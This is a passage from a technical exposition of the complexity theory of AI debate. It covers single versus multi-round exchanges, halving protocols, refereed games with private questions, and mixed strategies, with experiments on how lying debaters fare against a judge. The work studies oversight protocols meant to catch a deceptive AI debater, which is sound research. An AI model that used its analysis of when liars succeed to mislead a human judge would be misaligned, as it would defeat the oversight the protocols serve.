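Without the relaxation, a single exchange is very unlikely to be enough, at least for formulas, which are circuits where each intermediate result is used only once. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) proves that deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of at most a given size is complete for Σ2P under Turing reductions. This means that a polynomial-time procedure could solve every problem in Σ2P if it could get correct answers to a series of such questions. By Russell and Sundaram's theorem about helpers, described in the previous section, one simultaneous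 exchange can replace any such series of exchanges. So if one exchange could settle the exact question about formulas, it could settle everything in Σ2P, and the whole polynomial hierarchy would shrink to S2P, which complexity theorists don't expect.

In these examples the judge can run C to find the right output. If the judge can't compute the function, the list also has to let the judge check what the right outputs are. Suppose the question is whether a small circuit can recognise which formulas have a satisfying assignment. The judge can make Alice's circuit print a satisfying assignment with every yes, so its only possible mistake is to reject a satisfiable formula. Bob then needs satisfiable formulas that the circuit will reject, and he can add a satisfying assignment to each for the judge to check. Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta showed in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits* that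 if the problem has no small circuits, one short list of satisfiable formulas is enough to catch every small circuit in a mistake.

### Committing to a claim

In all of these examples Bob knows in advance that Alice will argue for yes, which in the circuit example means that a smaller circuit exists. He doesn't know her argument, which in that example is the circuit itself. Fixing the claims before the debate starts can help the honest side, but if the arguments are fixed too, neither side can reply to the other.

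The 2018 handwritten-digit experiment tested the effect of committing to a claim. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. On its own, it identified 59.4% of images correctly from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Irving and colleagues had one player be honest and the other lie. In one version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. In the other, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed and stick to it.

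| Pixels shown | Honest side wins, liar free to change digit | Honest side wins, liar's digit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures average over who moved first. Fixing the liar's digit also made the order of play matter much less. The honest player's advantage from moving second fell from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9 with four pixels, and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six. Irving and colleagues conclude that a liar does much better if the lie can change in response to what the honest player reveals. They had also helped the committed liar by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and counting a win for the liar if any succeeded.

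Some of the improvement may have come from a change in the judge's task. The judge chose among all ten digits when the digit was free, but only between the two the players had named when it was fixed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this easier choice from the effect of preventing the liar from changing its digit. In both versions the players took turns, and each could choose the next pixel after seeing the earlier ones. The results therefore apply to players who commit to a claim but can still adapt their arguments for it.

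Announcing a claim also does little to help an ideal debater when there are only a few possible claims. Suppose Alice must announce one of nine digits before both sides write their statements at the same time. Without the announcement, Bob could write a labelled refutation of each digit, and the judge would read the one that applies. This works whenever the number of possible claims is polynomial in the length of the question, but fails if the claim can be a long text. If Alice has to announce the circuit itself as her answer, Bob reads it before he writes, and the exchange becomes a debate with a reply.

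Nine refutations may still be more than a judge can take in. In the digit experiment, the judge saw at most six pixels, so the honest player couldn't prepare for every lie by revealing more of the image. How much a missing reply lowers the limit therefore also depends on how much the judge can take in.

### A listener with time for two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this loss in an economic model of a very short debate. A listener has to choose between two outcomes, one favoured by Alice and the other by Bob. Each of five aspects of the question supports one of the outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that at least three aspects support. Both debaters know which outcome each aspect supports, but the listener doesn't. A debater can't lie about an aspect and can raise only aspects that support their own side. The listener has time for two arguments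 in total and decides by a rule fixed in advance.

There are 32 possible combinations of aspects, all weighted equally. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the fewest wrong decisions that any rule can achieve in each of three formats.

| Format | Minimum number of mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters present one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents an argument and the other replies | 3 |

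In this model, hearing both sides at once is worse than hearing only one. The best rule for a single speaker divides the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and the speaker wins by presenting two favourable aspects from the same group. A speaker who is right always has such a pair, so the rule errs only in the four cases where a speaker has just two favourable aspects and both are in the same group.

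One of the best rules for simultaneous arguments places five aspects in a circle, numbered 1 to 5. Bob wins if his aspect is next to Alice's, and otherwise Alice wins. Suppose aspects 1 and 2 support Alice and the other three support Bob, so Bob should win.

| | Bob: 3 | Bob: 4 | Bob: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1 | Alice | Alice | Bob |
| Alice: 2 | Bob | Alice | Alice |

Aspect 4 never helps Bob, and the remaining columns form the two-by-two grid. Bob has the better case but has to guess which aspect Alice will raise, so with best play he wins half the time. The side that is right has the same problem in ten of the 32 combinations, Bob in five and Alice in five. Each of the ten counts as half a mistake, which gives the total of five. In the other 22 combinations the rule always gives the right decision.

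If Bob gets a reply but the rule stays the same, he would win all ten of these cases, including the five where Alice is right, so the listener would still make five mistakes. A rule designed for a debate with a reply can cut that to three. Under that rule, if Alice raises aspect 1, she loses only if Bob answers with 2. Her 2 loses to 3 or 5, her 3 to 4, her 4 to 2 or 5, and her 5 to 1 or 4. Alice therefore wins if she raises 1 and Bob answers with 3, and also if she raises 3 and he answers with 1. No ranking of the aspects by strength could produce this. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule in their model has a reply and contains at least one pair of aspects like this.

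Such a rule can work because the listener can also learn from Bob's reply about the aspects he didn't raise. Suppose Alice raises aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3. Bob would have won by raising aspect 2, so the listener can infer that it supports Alice. She then has two aspects to Bob's one, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the remaining two supports her. When the debaters speak at the same time, the listener can't make this inference, because Bob doesn't know which aspect would have answered Alice's.

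Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people read replies in a similar way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had deteriorated in Bangkok. Half of a group of 38 chose Manila as the best counterexample, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although nothing in the question made a nearby city more relevant. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels. The researchers' explanation is that someone who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that Manila would have been bad for their case. They call the experiments suggestive and say their intuition needs more testing. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* considers only debates where the second side may respond, because Glazer and Rubinstein are interested in what makes a counterargument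 strong.

If debaters may make claims without proving them, the model also has a format with a reply that never produces a mistake. Alice names three aspects that she says support her. Bob wins if he can show that one of them supports him, and otherwise she wins. If Alice should win, she can name three that do support her. If she should lose, at least one of the three supports Bob, and he can show it to the listener. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. It is still the clearest example in their paper of what a reply can do, since it lets the listener judge a claim about three aspects by checking only one.

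If Bob has to choose his aspect before hearing Alice's list, the same rule makes about 9.6 mistakes on average across the 32 combinations, up from none. When only two aspects support Alice, she lists those and one of Bob's three at random, and he picks the false one only a third of the time. When only one supports her, he picks a false one half the time, and when none do, three times in five. Bob can avoid guessing by showing three aspects in his favour, since only two then remain for Alice's list, but the listener would have to check three aspects instead of one.

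## How far one exchange falls short of many rounds

A debate with many rounds can determine exactly how many items are in a set far too large to list, which a single simultaneous exchange almost certainly can't do. Counting is therefore a good example of what the extra rounds add.

### Cutting a false total in half

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as their example. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then say how many lie between 1 and 8 and how many between 9 and 16, and her two counts must add up to seven. The correct counts are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in the same way, and they continue until a single number is in dispute.

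| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her split | Correct split | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 = 3 × 5, Alice loses. She could have put the mistake in a different range, but she couldn't have avoided one, because two correct parts never add up to a wrong total.

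Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about the primes up to 2ⁿ needs n splits. With n = 300, the range contains about 10⁹⁰ numbers, but the judge checks only 300 additions and tests one number for primality. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10⁴⁵ in this case.

The debate is shorter if Alice divides each range into more parts. With 1,024 parts instead of two, thirty splits are enough for the primes up to 2³⁰⁰. But if the number of splits is fixed, the parts soon become too many to write down as the range grows. Three splits would need 2¹⁰⁰ parts each, or about 10³⁰.

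The same method counts anything the judge can check one item at a time, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. It also works on computations, where the debaters split the running time instead of numbers. Alice says what is in a computer's memory halfway through a long calculation and at the end. Bob says which half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until only one step is left, which the judge runs. A computer with m bits of memory must either stop within about 2ᵐ steps or repeat itself forever, so about m splits are enough. A debate with polynomially many turns can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE.

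### Writing the whole debate down at once

Alice and Bob could try to fit their debate about the primes up to 16 into one simultaneous exchange. Each would write a record of the number of primes in every range that might come up. Each record would have 31 totals, covering one range of 16 numbers, two of eight, four of four, eight of two and 16 single numbers. The judge starts with the two overall totals, 7 and 6, moves to a half on which the records differ, and keeps halving until it reaches a single number on which they differ. It then tests whether that number is prime. If the totals for two halves in a record don't add up to the total for the range they came from, the debater who wrote it loses. The truthful debater always wins, and the judge looks at only a few entries from each record.

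For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, each record would need about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, but a statement can have only polynomially many. Bob can't shorten his record by preparing for Alice's particular lie. To reach a count of seven primes up to 16, she only has to pass off one of the ten non-primes as a prime. In the long debate, Bob follows her splits until he finds the false prime. In a simultaneous exchange, he would have to guess which number she chose, and more than 99 in every 100 numbers up to 2³⁰⁰ are not prime.

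This rules out only one way of condensing the debate. A judge using a cleverer rule might still settle the count from two short statements, and the evidence against that is less direct.

### What would follow if one exchange could count

The evidence comes from counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Suppose a single simultaneous exchange could decide, for any formula and any number k, whether the formula has at least k satisfying assignments.

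1. A polynomial-time procedure that could hold such exchanges would be able to find the exact count, by halving the range of possible counts with each question. For a formula with n variables it would need n + 1 questions.
2. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time procedure can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it has a helper that gives exact counts.
3. By Russell and Sundaram's theorem about helpers, one simultaneous exchange can replace the whole series of exchanges that such a procedure would hold.
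4. One exchange could therefore settle everything that any debate with a fixed number of turns can settle.

If one simultaneous exchange could settle how many satisfying assignments a formula has, Toda's theorem would put the whole polynomial hierarchy inside S2P, the class of problems that one such exchange can decide. Since S2P lies inside the hierarchy, the two would be equal. A judge could then decide as much from two statements written independently as from a debate of a thousand turns, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely. If one exchange could decide all of PSPACE, the same collapse would follow without Toda's theorem, because PSPACE contains the hierarchy. The argument doesn't apply to counting primes, since nobody has shown that this is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

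One exchange is probably enough for approximate counting. Under Shaltiel and Umans's hardness assumption, an NP oracle is enough for this task, and one exchange can replace the oracle. Two statements might then be enough to tell whether a formula has about a million satisfying assignments or about a hundred million, but not whether it has exactly 1,000,000.

Fortnow and colleagues found a similar boundary for estimating the value of a one-shot game. In the grid of ones and zeros that a judge's rule defines, the value is Alice's chance of winning when both sides randomize their statements optimally. A single exchange can settle whether the value is above 0.6 or below 0.4, if one of these is known to be true. Estimating the value to within a factor of two is a problem in PSPACE, and one exchange can't settle it unless the hierarchy collapses. Such an estimate would have to distinguish a value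 of zero from a value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The value is zero exactly when some column contains only zeros, so the estimate would show whether Alice could beat every column if she saw it first, which normally takes a reply to find out.

None of this proves that the gap exists. If P equalled PSPACE, the judge could answer all these questions without hearing either side. Irving and colleagues write that the class of counting problems is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but that is also unproved.

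### Data too large to read

One exchange is provably weaker than many rounds when the judge can only sample the data. Irving and colleagues want debate to cover questions about material that nobody could read in full, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, with the debaters revealing small parts of it. Suppose the material is a list of N = 2ⁿ bits. Both debaters know the whole list, but the judge can look up only polynomially many entries, measured in n. The judge must decide whether the list contains an odd number of 1s.

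Halving works here too. Suppose Alice claims that the list 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, which has four 1s, has an odd number of them.

1. Each half really has an odd number of 1s. To make the total odd, Alice has to call one half odd and the other even. She calls the right half even, and Bob points to it.
2. The right half is 0 0 1 0. Alice says that both of its pairs are even, and Bob points to the second pair.
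3. Alice says that both entries in this pair are 0. Bob points to the first of them, which is the seventh entry in the list.
4. The judge looks it up and finds a 1.

A list of 2ⁿ bits takes n splits, and the judge looks up only one entry.

If Alice spoke alone, she could never prove that the number was odd. The judge would accept her statement after looking up a few entries, and would still accept it if one of the other entries were changed, which would make the number even. With more speakers, the impossibility proof is harder and uses circuits.

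Once everything the debaters say is fixed, the judge looks up a small number of entries, so we can write its verdict as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each pattern of entries that leads it to name Alice the winner. Alice's choice of a statement becomes an OR over everything she could say, and Bob's becomes an AND over everything he could say. A debate with a fixed number of turns therefore corresponds to a circuit with a fixed number of alternating layers of ORs and ANDs, whose size is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

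Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in the early 1980s that circuits like this need more than polynomially many gates to tell odd from even. Proofs of this kind work by setting most of the entries at random. This simplifies the bottom layers so much that ANDs feeding into ORs can be rewritten as ORs feeding into ANDs and merged with the layer above. Each repetition removes a layer. In the end the output depends on only a few of the remaining entries, but the correct answer depends on all of them.

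Their bound wasn't strong enough for debates, because debates also give circuits with more than polynomially many gates in N. Andrew Yao proved an exponential bound in 1985, and Johan Håstad improved it to nearly the best possible in 1986. A debate of one statement and one reply gives a circuit with three layers, for which Håstad's bound is 2 to a power proportional to √N. With N = 2⁶⁰, √N is about a billion. If each statement has n² = 3,600 bits and the judge looks up at most 3,600 entries, the debate's circuit has size about 2 to the power of 10,000, far below Håstad's bound.

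No fixed number of turns is therefore enough once the list is long. A single simultaneous exchange isn't enough either, because any rule that works for simultaneous statements also works when Bob may reply, even if the judge samples. Håstad's bound also implies that a debate needs at least on the order of n/log n turns. Alice can match that by splitting each range into polynomially many parts, so the splitting method is optimal up to a constant factor.

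This result is about exact answers. Irving and colleagues say that questions resting on statistics need a debate of at least logarithmic depth, even if the statistic is only the average of a large data set, and their natural protocol for this again splits the data into smaller and smaller sets. If a rough average is good enough, the judge can take a random sample instead of holding a debate. In a sample of 10,000 entries, the share of 1s will usually be within about one percentage point of the share in the whole list, however long it is.

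The proof assumes the judge can only look up the data. If a short program produced the data, a judge might learn something by studying the program, and no proof rules this out.

### Speaking at the same time in every round

Alice and Bob can also hold the prime debate with simultaneous statements, as long as there are several rounds. In the first round they give their totals, 7 and 6. In the second, each splits the range, Alice into 4 + 3 and Bob into 4 + 2. Their counts differ for the numbers from 9 to 16, so both split that range in the third round, and by the fifth they disagree about whether 15 is prime. Neither has to choose which half to examine, because the difference between their statements shows which one to split next.

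Simultaneous rounds can simulate any alternating debate, because the judge can ignore whatever a debater says out of turn. Two simultaneous rounds are enough to simulate a debate with one statement and one reply, whichever side goes first, and polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE.

Simultaneous debates with many rounds can't decide anything outside PSPACE, by the same argument that places S2P inside Σ2P. A plan that wins the simultaneous debate still wins if one side may read the other's statement in each round before writing. The judge's rule therefore also works in an alternating debate, and alternating debates can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

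The limit stays the same if the debaters can choose statements at random and the right side only has to win with high probability. In each round, a short list of statements can replace the random choice with little loss, as in Lipton and Young's sampling argument. A computer with polynomial memory can try the possible lists one after another. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys other changes to open debates of many rounds, including replacing one debater with a player who only tosses coins. The limit in each case is PSPACE.

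### A private question for each side

In a refereed game, a judge exchanges messages with two competing players and may speak to each in private. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in *Making Games Short* (1997) that one round of such a game is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE. The judge flips coins, sends each side a question that the other can't see, and receives one answer from each, so neither side can reply to the other. The right side only has to win with high probability.

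Their method turns the dispute into one about polynomials. The formula in the earlier example is true when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for the others. Its four values add up to 2, the number of satisfying assignments. We can also evaluate g at other numbers, such as g(8, 3) = −37, and the judge can use these values to catch a false count.

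Suppose one side says the count is 2 and the other says 3. The judge picks two numbers at random, say 8 and 3. It tells only Alice the 8 and keeps the 3 to itself.

1. Alice sends a formula for g(8, t). The correct one is 8 − 15t.
2. Bob sends a formula for g(t, 0) + g(t, 1), which is the part of the count that belongs to x₁ = t. The correct one is 1, whatever t is.
3. The judge works out g(8, 3) and checks that Alice's formula also gives −37 at t = 3. If it doesn't, Alice loses.
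4. The judge adds the values of Alice's formula at t = 0 and t = 1, which gives 8 − 7 = 1, and checks that Bob's formula gives the same at t = 8. If it doesn't, Bob loses.
5. The judge adds the values of Bob's formula at t = 0 and t = 1. The result, 2, is the count.

If Bob wants the count to come out as 3, he might send 1 + t, but this gives 9 at t = 8 instead of 1. The formula (23 − t)/15 would pass, because it gives 1 at t = 8 and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Bob could choose it only if he knew that the judge would use 8, though. Bob's formula and the correct one must both describe straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the judge picks at random from a million numbers, a false formula has at most a one in a million chance of passing.

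In the halving protocol, a lie can be in just one of 2ⁿ branches, so Bob has to follow Alice's splits to find it. A false polynomial, however, is wrong almost everywhere, so the judge can find the error by testing a random point, as long as the polynomial's author doesn't know the point in advance.

With three variables there are three polynomials, and this division of labour no longer works. Each later polynomial depends on the numbers at which the judge will test the earlier ones, so the debater who writes it has to know those numbers. But a debater must not know the number at which their own polynomial will be tested, which means the three polynomials would take three debaters.

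Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, describe a protocol, built on Feige and Kilian's, that needs only two. The judge draws a random line through the point where it will test one of Alice's polynomials and starts the next sum from another point on that line. Alice learns where the next sum starts, but she can't infer the test point from it because the line is random. Bob sees the line and links the two points by sending a polynomial for the values along it. He can't prepare for his own test because he doesn't know where on the line the next sum starts. The judge hides that point from him by giving Alice a random curve for the next sum.

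The judge then checks the polynomials in order, from a value it can find out for itself to the total in dispute. If a polynomial fails its test, the judge decides against the side that wrote it. Everything the judge has checked up to then is very probably correct, so the failure shows who is lying.

Kol and Raz apply this to circuits. For a circuit with s gates arranged in d layers, the messages have length d times a power of log s. We can turn a computation that uses polynomial memory into a circuit that may have exponentially many gates but only polynomially many layers, so the messages stay short enough for a polynomial-time judge to read.

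Extra rounds still save work. Kol and Raz let the debaters first search for a stretch of the circuit where they agree on the values going in but disagree on those coming out. The search works by splitting, as in the prime debate, but into many parts instead of two. In a circuit with a million layers, one round of searching leaves at most 2,000 layers to examine in the final round, and two rounds leave at most 200.

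The polynomial method works only if the judge's rule can be written as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that a computation can consult. They point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for such computations, including the theorem that lets a judge check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single prover. Feige and Kilian's proof uses the same type of algebra. In Kol and Raz's setting, the judge also needs one value of a polynomial that depends on the entire input, which a judge who can only sample a huge list couldn't compute. Halving doesn't need a formula, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to a single question for a person to answer. A designer who wants to replace rounds with private questions therefore needs a judge whose rule can be written as a formula.

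### Private rounds, and how to read the names

Theorists number refereed games in conflicting ways. Ghosh and Watrous count turns. In their notation, RG(1) is the class for games in which each side sends the judge one message without first hearing from the judge, and it equals S2P. RG(2) is the class for games with one question and one answer, and it equals PSPACE. They warn that Feige and Kilian count rounds and use RG(1) for the question-and-answer game. A reader who sees "RG(1) equals PSPACE" therefore has to check which numbering the author uses.

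With polynomially many private rounds, the judge can decide exactly the problems in EXP, those a computer can solve in exponential time. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that the judge can decide nothing outside EXP, and Feige and Kilian showed that it can decide everything in EXP. EXP is known to be larger than P, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is. Much less is known about games with a fixed number of turns above two. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, described their power as an open question. The Complexity Zoo's entry on *RG* also includes the question of whether every fixed number of turns gives only PSPACE.

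The judge's power can grow again if one side forgets what it has said. Feigenbaum reports that the class of problems the judge can decide becomes NEXP if the debater for yes has an imperfect memory and the debater for no doesn't. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs. A forgetful debater can't keep a false story consistent over many questions, much as two suspects questioned in separate rooms can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes and Christiano with extending AI debate to NEXP in 2020 through a form of cross-examination.

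| Format | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| One statement each, at the same time | S2P |
| One statement and one reply | Σ2P |
| Polynomially many public rounds, alternating or simultaneous | PSPACE |
| One private question to each side, one answer from each | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private rounds | EXP |
| The same, but the debater for yes forgets | NEXP |

### The feature that causes the limit

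Many simultaneous rounds reach PSPACE, so speaking at the same time isn't what limits the single exchange. Writing only once isn't the limit either, because one answer from each side is enough to reach PSPACE when the judge has asked private questions. The judge's coins aren't enough by themselves, because the class is still S2P if the judge flips them after the statements are in.

The questions also have to be secret. If the judge announced the same random question to both sides before they wrote, each possible question would lead to an ordinary simultaneous exchange. A randomized polynomial-time procedure with an NP oracle could sample some of these questions, estimate Alice's chance of winning each exchange using Fortnow and colleagues' method for finding near-optimal strategies, and average the estimates. The format could then decide only problems in the polynomial hierarchy, which almost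 certainly doesn't contain all of PSPACE.

Over many rounds, a debater learns where the opponent's lie is and can attack it. With private questions, a debater has to answer without knowing which part of the answer the judge will test. A single simultaneous exchange has neither feature, so it can decide only problems in S2P.

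## Debaters with no winning statement, or who cannot find it

The definition of S2P guarantees that the correct side has a statement that beats anything the opponent could submit. A real judge may follow a rule without this guarantee, and then the verdict depends partly on luck. Even if a winning statement exists, a debater who knows the right answer may be unable to find it.

### A judge whose preferences run in a circle

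Suppose a judge finds a vivid story more convincing than a statistic, a statistic more convincing than an expert's opinion, and an expert's opinion more convincing than a story. Alice and Bob must each build their statement around one of the three. If they choose the same kind, the judge declares Alice the winner.

| | Bob: story | Bob: statistic | Bob: expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: story | Alice | Alice | Bob |
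| Alice: statistic | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Alice: expert | Alice | Bob | Alice |

Neither side has a winning statement, because every row contains a win for Bob and every column contains a win for Alice. Bob could beat Alice's choice if he could predict it, so she should be unpredictable. If she picks each of the three with equal probability, she wins with probability 2/3 whatever Bob submits. Bob can hold her to that by choosing at random as well, so the value of this game is 2/3. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

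Alice wins two debates in three whether or not she is right, so a single verdict from this judge gives no information about whether she is right. If the judge gave ties to Bob instead, she would win one in three, again regardless of who is right.

Taking turns would remove the luck. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) proves that in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see every earlier move, a player whose equilibrium strategy chooses between several moves at random could instead always make any one of those moves and do equally well. But with this judge, Bob would win every debate when he spoke second, just as the last speaker always wins in the heads-and-tails grid, so the verdict would be predictable but still unrelated to the truth.

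A rule chosen at random almost never gives either side a winning statement. Suppose statements are 10 bits long and we fill each cell of the 1,024 by 1,024 grid by flipping a fair coin. The chance that any row is all ones or any column all zeros is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) reports that mixed strategies have a significant advantage over fixed choices in typical games. Randomness is commonly believed to add little to efficient algorithms, and the paper suggests that this belief can hold only if grids of algorithms against inputs are highly structured. The judges' rules in S2P also need structure, such as a consistent ranking of the statements, to give one side a winning statement.

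### Replacing chance with a long list

Some rules fall between a circular rule and one that always gives the right side a winning statement. Under these rules, the right side has no statement that always wins, but it has a good mixed strategy, a way of choosing its statement at random that might win at least two times in three against anything the opponent submits. The questions that such rules can decide form the class RG(1), in which the judge may flip coins too. Ghosh and Watrous explain that RG(1) equals S2P because a short list of statements can replace any mixed strategy.

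A mixed strategy over statements of m bits can give a different probability to each of 2ᵐ statements, far too many to write down when m is 1,000. Ingo Althöfer and, in the same year, Lipton and Young published results in 1994 showing that a debater can instead choose with equal probability from a list of k statements, some of which may be repeats. If

k > m·ln 2 / (2ε²),

some list of this length does less than ε worse than the original mixed strategy against every opposing statement. The proof goes as follows.

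1. Draw k statements at random, using the probabilities of the mixed strategy.
2. Take one opposing statement. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples strays from its expected value, the list does worse than the mixed strategy by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²).
3. There are 2ᵐ opposing statements, so the expected number against which the list does that badly is at most 2ᵐ × e^(−2kε²).
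4. If k exceeds the bound, this expected number is below 1. Some list must therefore do that badly against none of them.

For statements of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 34,700 statements, or roughly 4.3 megabytes of text. Doubling the length of each statement doubles the number of statements in the list, and halving ε quadruples it. The list doesn't have to grow with the number of statements in the original mixture. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding such lists when the whole grid is available.

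We can turn any rule of the RG(1) type into an ordinary simultaneous exchange. Each debater submits a list of statements, and the judge applies the old rule to every pair and declares whoever wins more pairs the winner. If the right side has a mixed strategy that wins at least two times in three, then a list with ε = 1/6 wins more than half the time against every single statement. It therefore wins more than half the pairs against every list, so it is a winning statement under the new rule. With 1,000-bit statements, each list has about 12,500 entries and the judge checks about 156 million pairs, which is a lot of work but still polynomial.

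If the old rule uses coin flips, each debater also submits a sequence of flips, and the judge combines the two as in Russell and Sundaram's protocol for MA. The result is random if either side chose its sequence at random, so the other side can't rig it. This gives a fixed rule for debaters who choose at random, and lists can replace their random choices as before.

The right side needs a clear margin over one half. If its best mixed strategy won only 51% of the time, the list for 1,000-bit statements would need about 3.5 million entries. If the margin shrank exponentially as questions got longer, the list would be too long for any polynomial-time judge to read.

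A designer can get a similar effect by holding many separate debates. If the right side wins each one with probability 0.6, the majority verdict of 101 debates is wrong about 2% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with the circular judge, because more debates would only show more clearly that Alice wins two debates in three.

One exchange can settle whether the value of such a game is clearly above or clearly below a threshold. Fortnow and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for promise-S2P, the version of S2P in which the rule has to work only on certain inputs, so every S2P question can be reduced to it. Computing the exact value is much harder. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed in 1995 that it is complete for EXP.

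### Knowing the answer but not the statement

Cai's algorithm, described earlier, can decide an S2P question without finding a winning statement. Fortnow showed in December 2025 that finding the statement is as hard as any problem in TFNP^NP.

TFNP is the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a polynomial-time procedure can check. One example is finding a prime factor of a whole number above 1. In TFNP^NP, the checking procedure may also consult an NP oracle. Finding a winning statement is in TFNP^NP because the definition of S2P guarantees that one exists, and a single oracle query can check a candidate. If the candidate is Alice's, the query is whether anything Bob could submit beats it.

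Fortnow also proved the converse, that every problem in TFNP^NP can be written as a search for a winning statement. For example, suppose the task is to find a string of 1,000 bits that no circuit with a 900-bit description can print. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings and at most 2⁹⁰⁰ such circuits, so a solution must exist. In the corresponding debate, Alice submits a string and Bob submits such a circuit. The judge runs the circuit, and Bob wins if it prints Alice's string, so Alice's winning statements are exactly the strings that solve the problem.

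In general, the procedure that checks a solution may ask the oracle many questions. Alice then submits a proposed solution, the oracle's answers during the check, and a proof for every yes. Bob picks one of her answers and submits a proof that it should have been yes. Alice wins if three conditions hold:

- the check accepts her solution when it uses her answers;
- all her proofs are sound;
- Bob hasn't proved that one of her no answers is false.

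An honest statement with a correct solution meets all three conditions against anything Bob submits. Conversely, a statement that always wins must contain a correct solution, because all its answers are true and the check accepts the solution. The answers must be true because a false yes would have no sound proof and Bob could refute a false no.

In these debates the answer is always yes, because a solution always exists, so the only difficulty is finding Alice's statement. That is easy in the string example, where almost any random string works, but other problems in the class may have just one solution among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

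Fortnow's construction makes a separate judge's rule for each problem in TFNP^NP, not one rule whose winning statements are the hardest to find. There may be no such rule. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) notes that theorists believe even TFNP has no complete problem, meaning one to which all the others reduce.

If we can decide NP questions, we can also find solutions by asking about one variable at a time, as in the search for the largest satisfying assignment. This method doesn't work for winning statements in general. Suppose all of Alice's winning statements begin with 0, and we ask whether she has one that begins with 1. If she has to begin with 1, it's possible that neither side has a winning statement. The definition of S2P guarantees that one side has one, so this question falls outside the definition, and a helper that only decides S2P questions could give either answer.

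Fortnow shows that any other way of getting from decisions to statements would have a surprising consequence.

1. Suppose a polynomial-time procedure could find winning statements using a helper that decides S2P questions.
2. Cai's algorithm can play the part of the helper, so a procedure with coin flips and an NP oracle could find winning statements. By Fortnow's theorem, it could then solve every problem in TFNP^NP.
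3. Take any question in Σ2P ∩ Π2P, the overlap described earlier. Either Alice has an opening statement that no reply can beat under one rule, or Bob has one under another rule.
4. Finding whichever of these exists is a problem in TFNP^NP, and the solution shows who is right. The whole overlap would therefore lie in ZPP^NP.

Nobody has ruled this out. Fortnow thinks S2P is unlikely to contain the overlap, but that question is also open.

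A language model wrote most of Fortnow's paper. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), he describes choosing a theorem he had never written up and producing the paper with eight prompts to Gemini 3 Pro. The model proved the main result without help, but its first argument for the consequence about Σ2P ∩ Π2P assumed that S2P contains this intersection. It corrected the argument when Fortnow pointed this out. Fortnow takes full responsibility for the paper, and its main proof is short enough to check by hand.

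### A list that wins almost every time

A debater who can't find a winning statement may still be able to find a list of statements from which a random pick is nearly as good. Fortnow and colleagues gave an algorithm, using coin flips and an NP oracle, that finds near-optimal mixed strategies for both sides, each a list of polynomial length. If Alice has a winning statement, the algorithm can give her a list from which a random pick wins at least 99% of the time against anything Bob submits. The list need not contain a winning statement, since each statement on it may lose to a different few of Bob's.

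The algorithm builds the list over repeated rounds of the game. It first treats all of Bob's statements as equally likely and finds a statement for Alice that does almost as well as possible against them. It then reduces the probability of each of Bob's statements that lost and finds a new statement for Alice against the new probabilities. Her statements from all the rounds make up the list.

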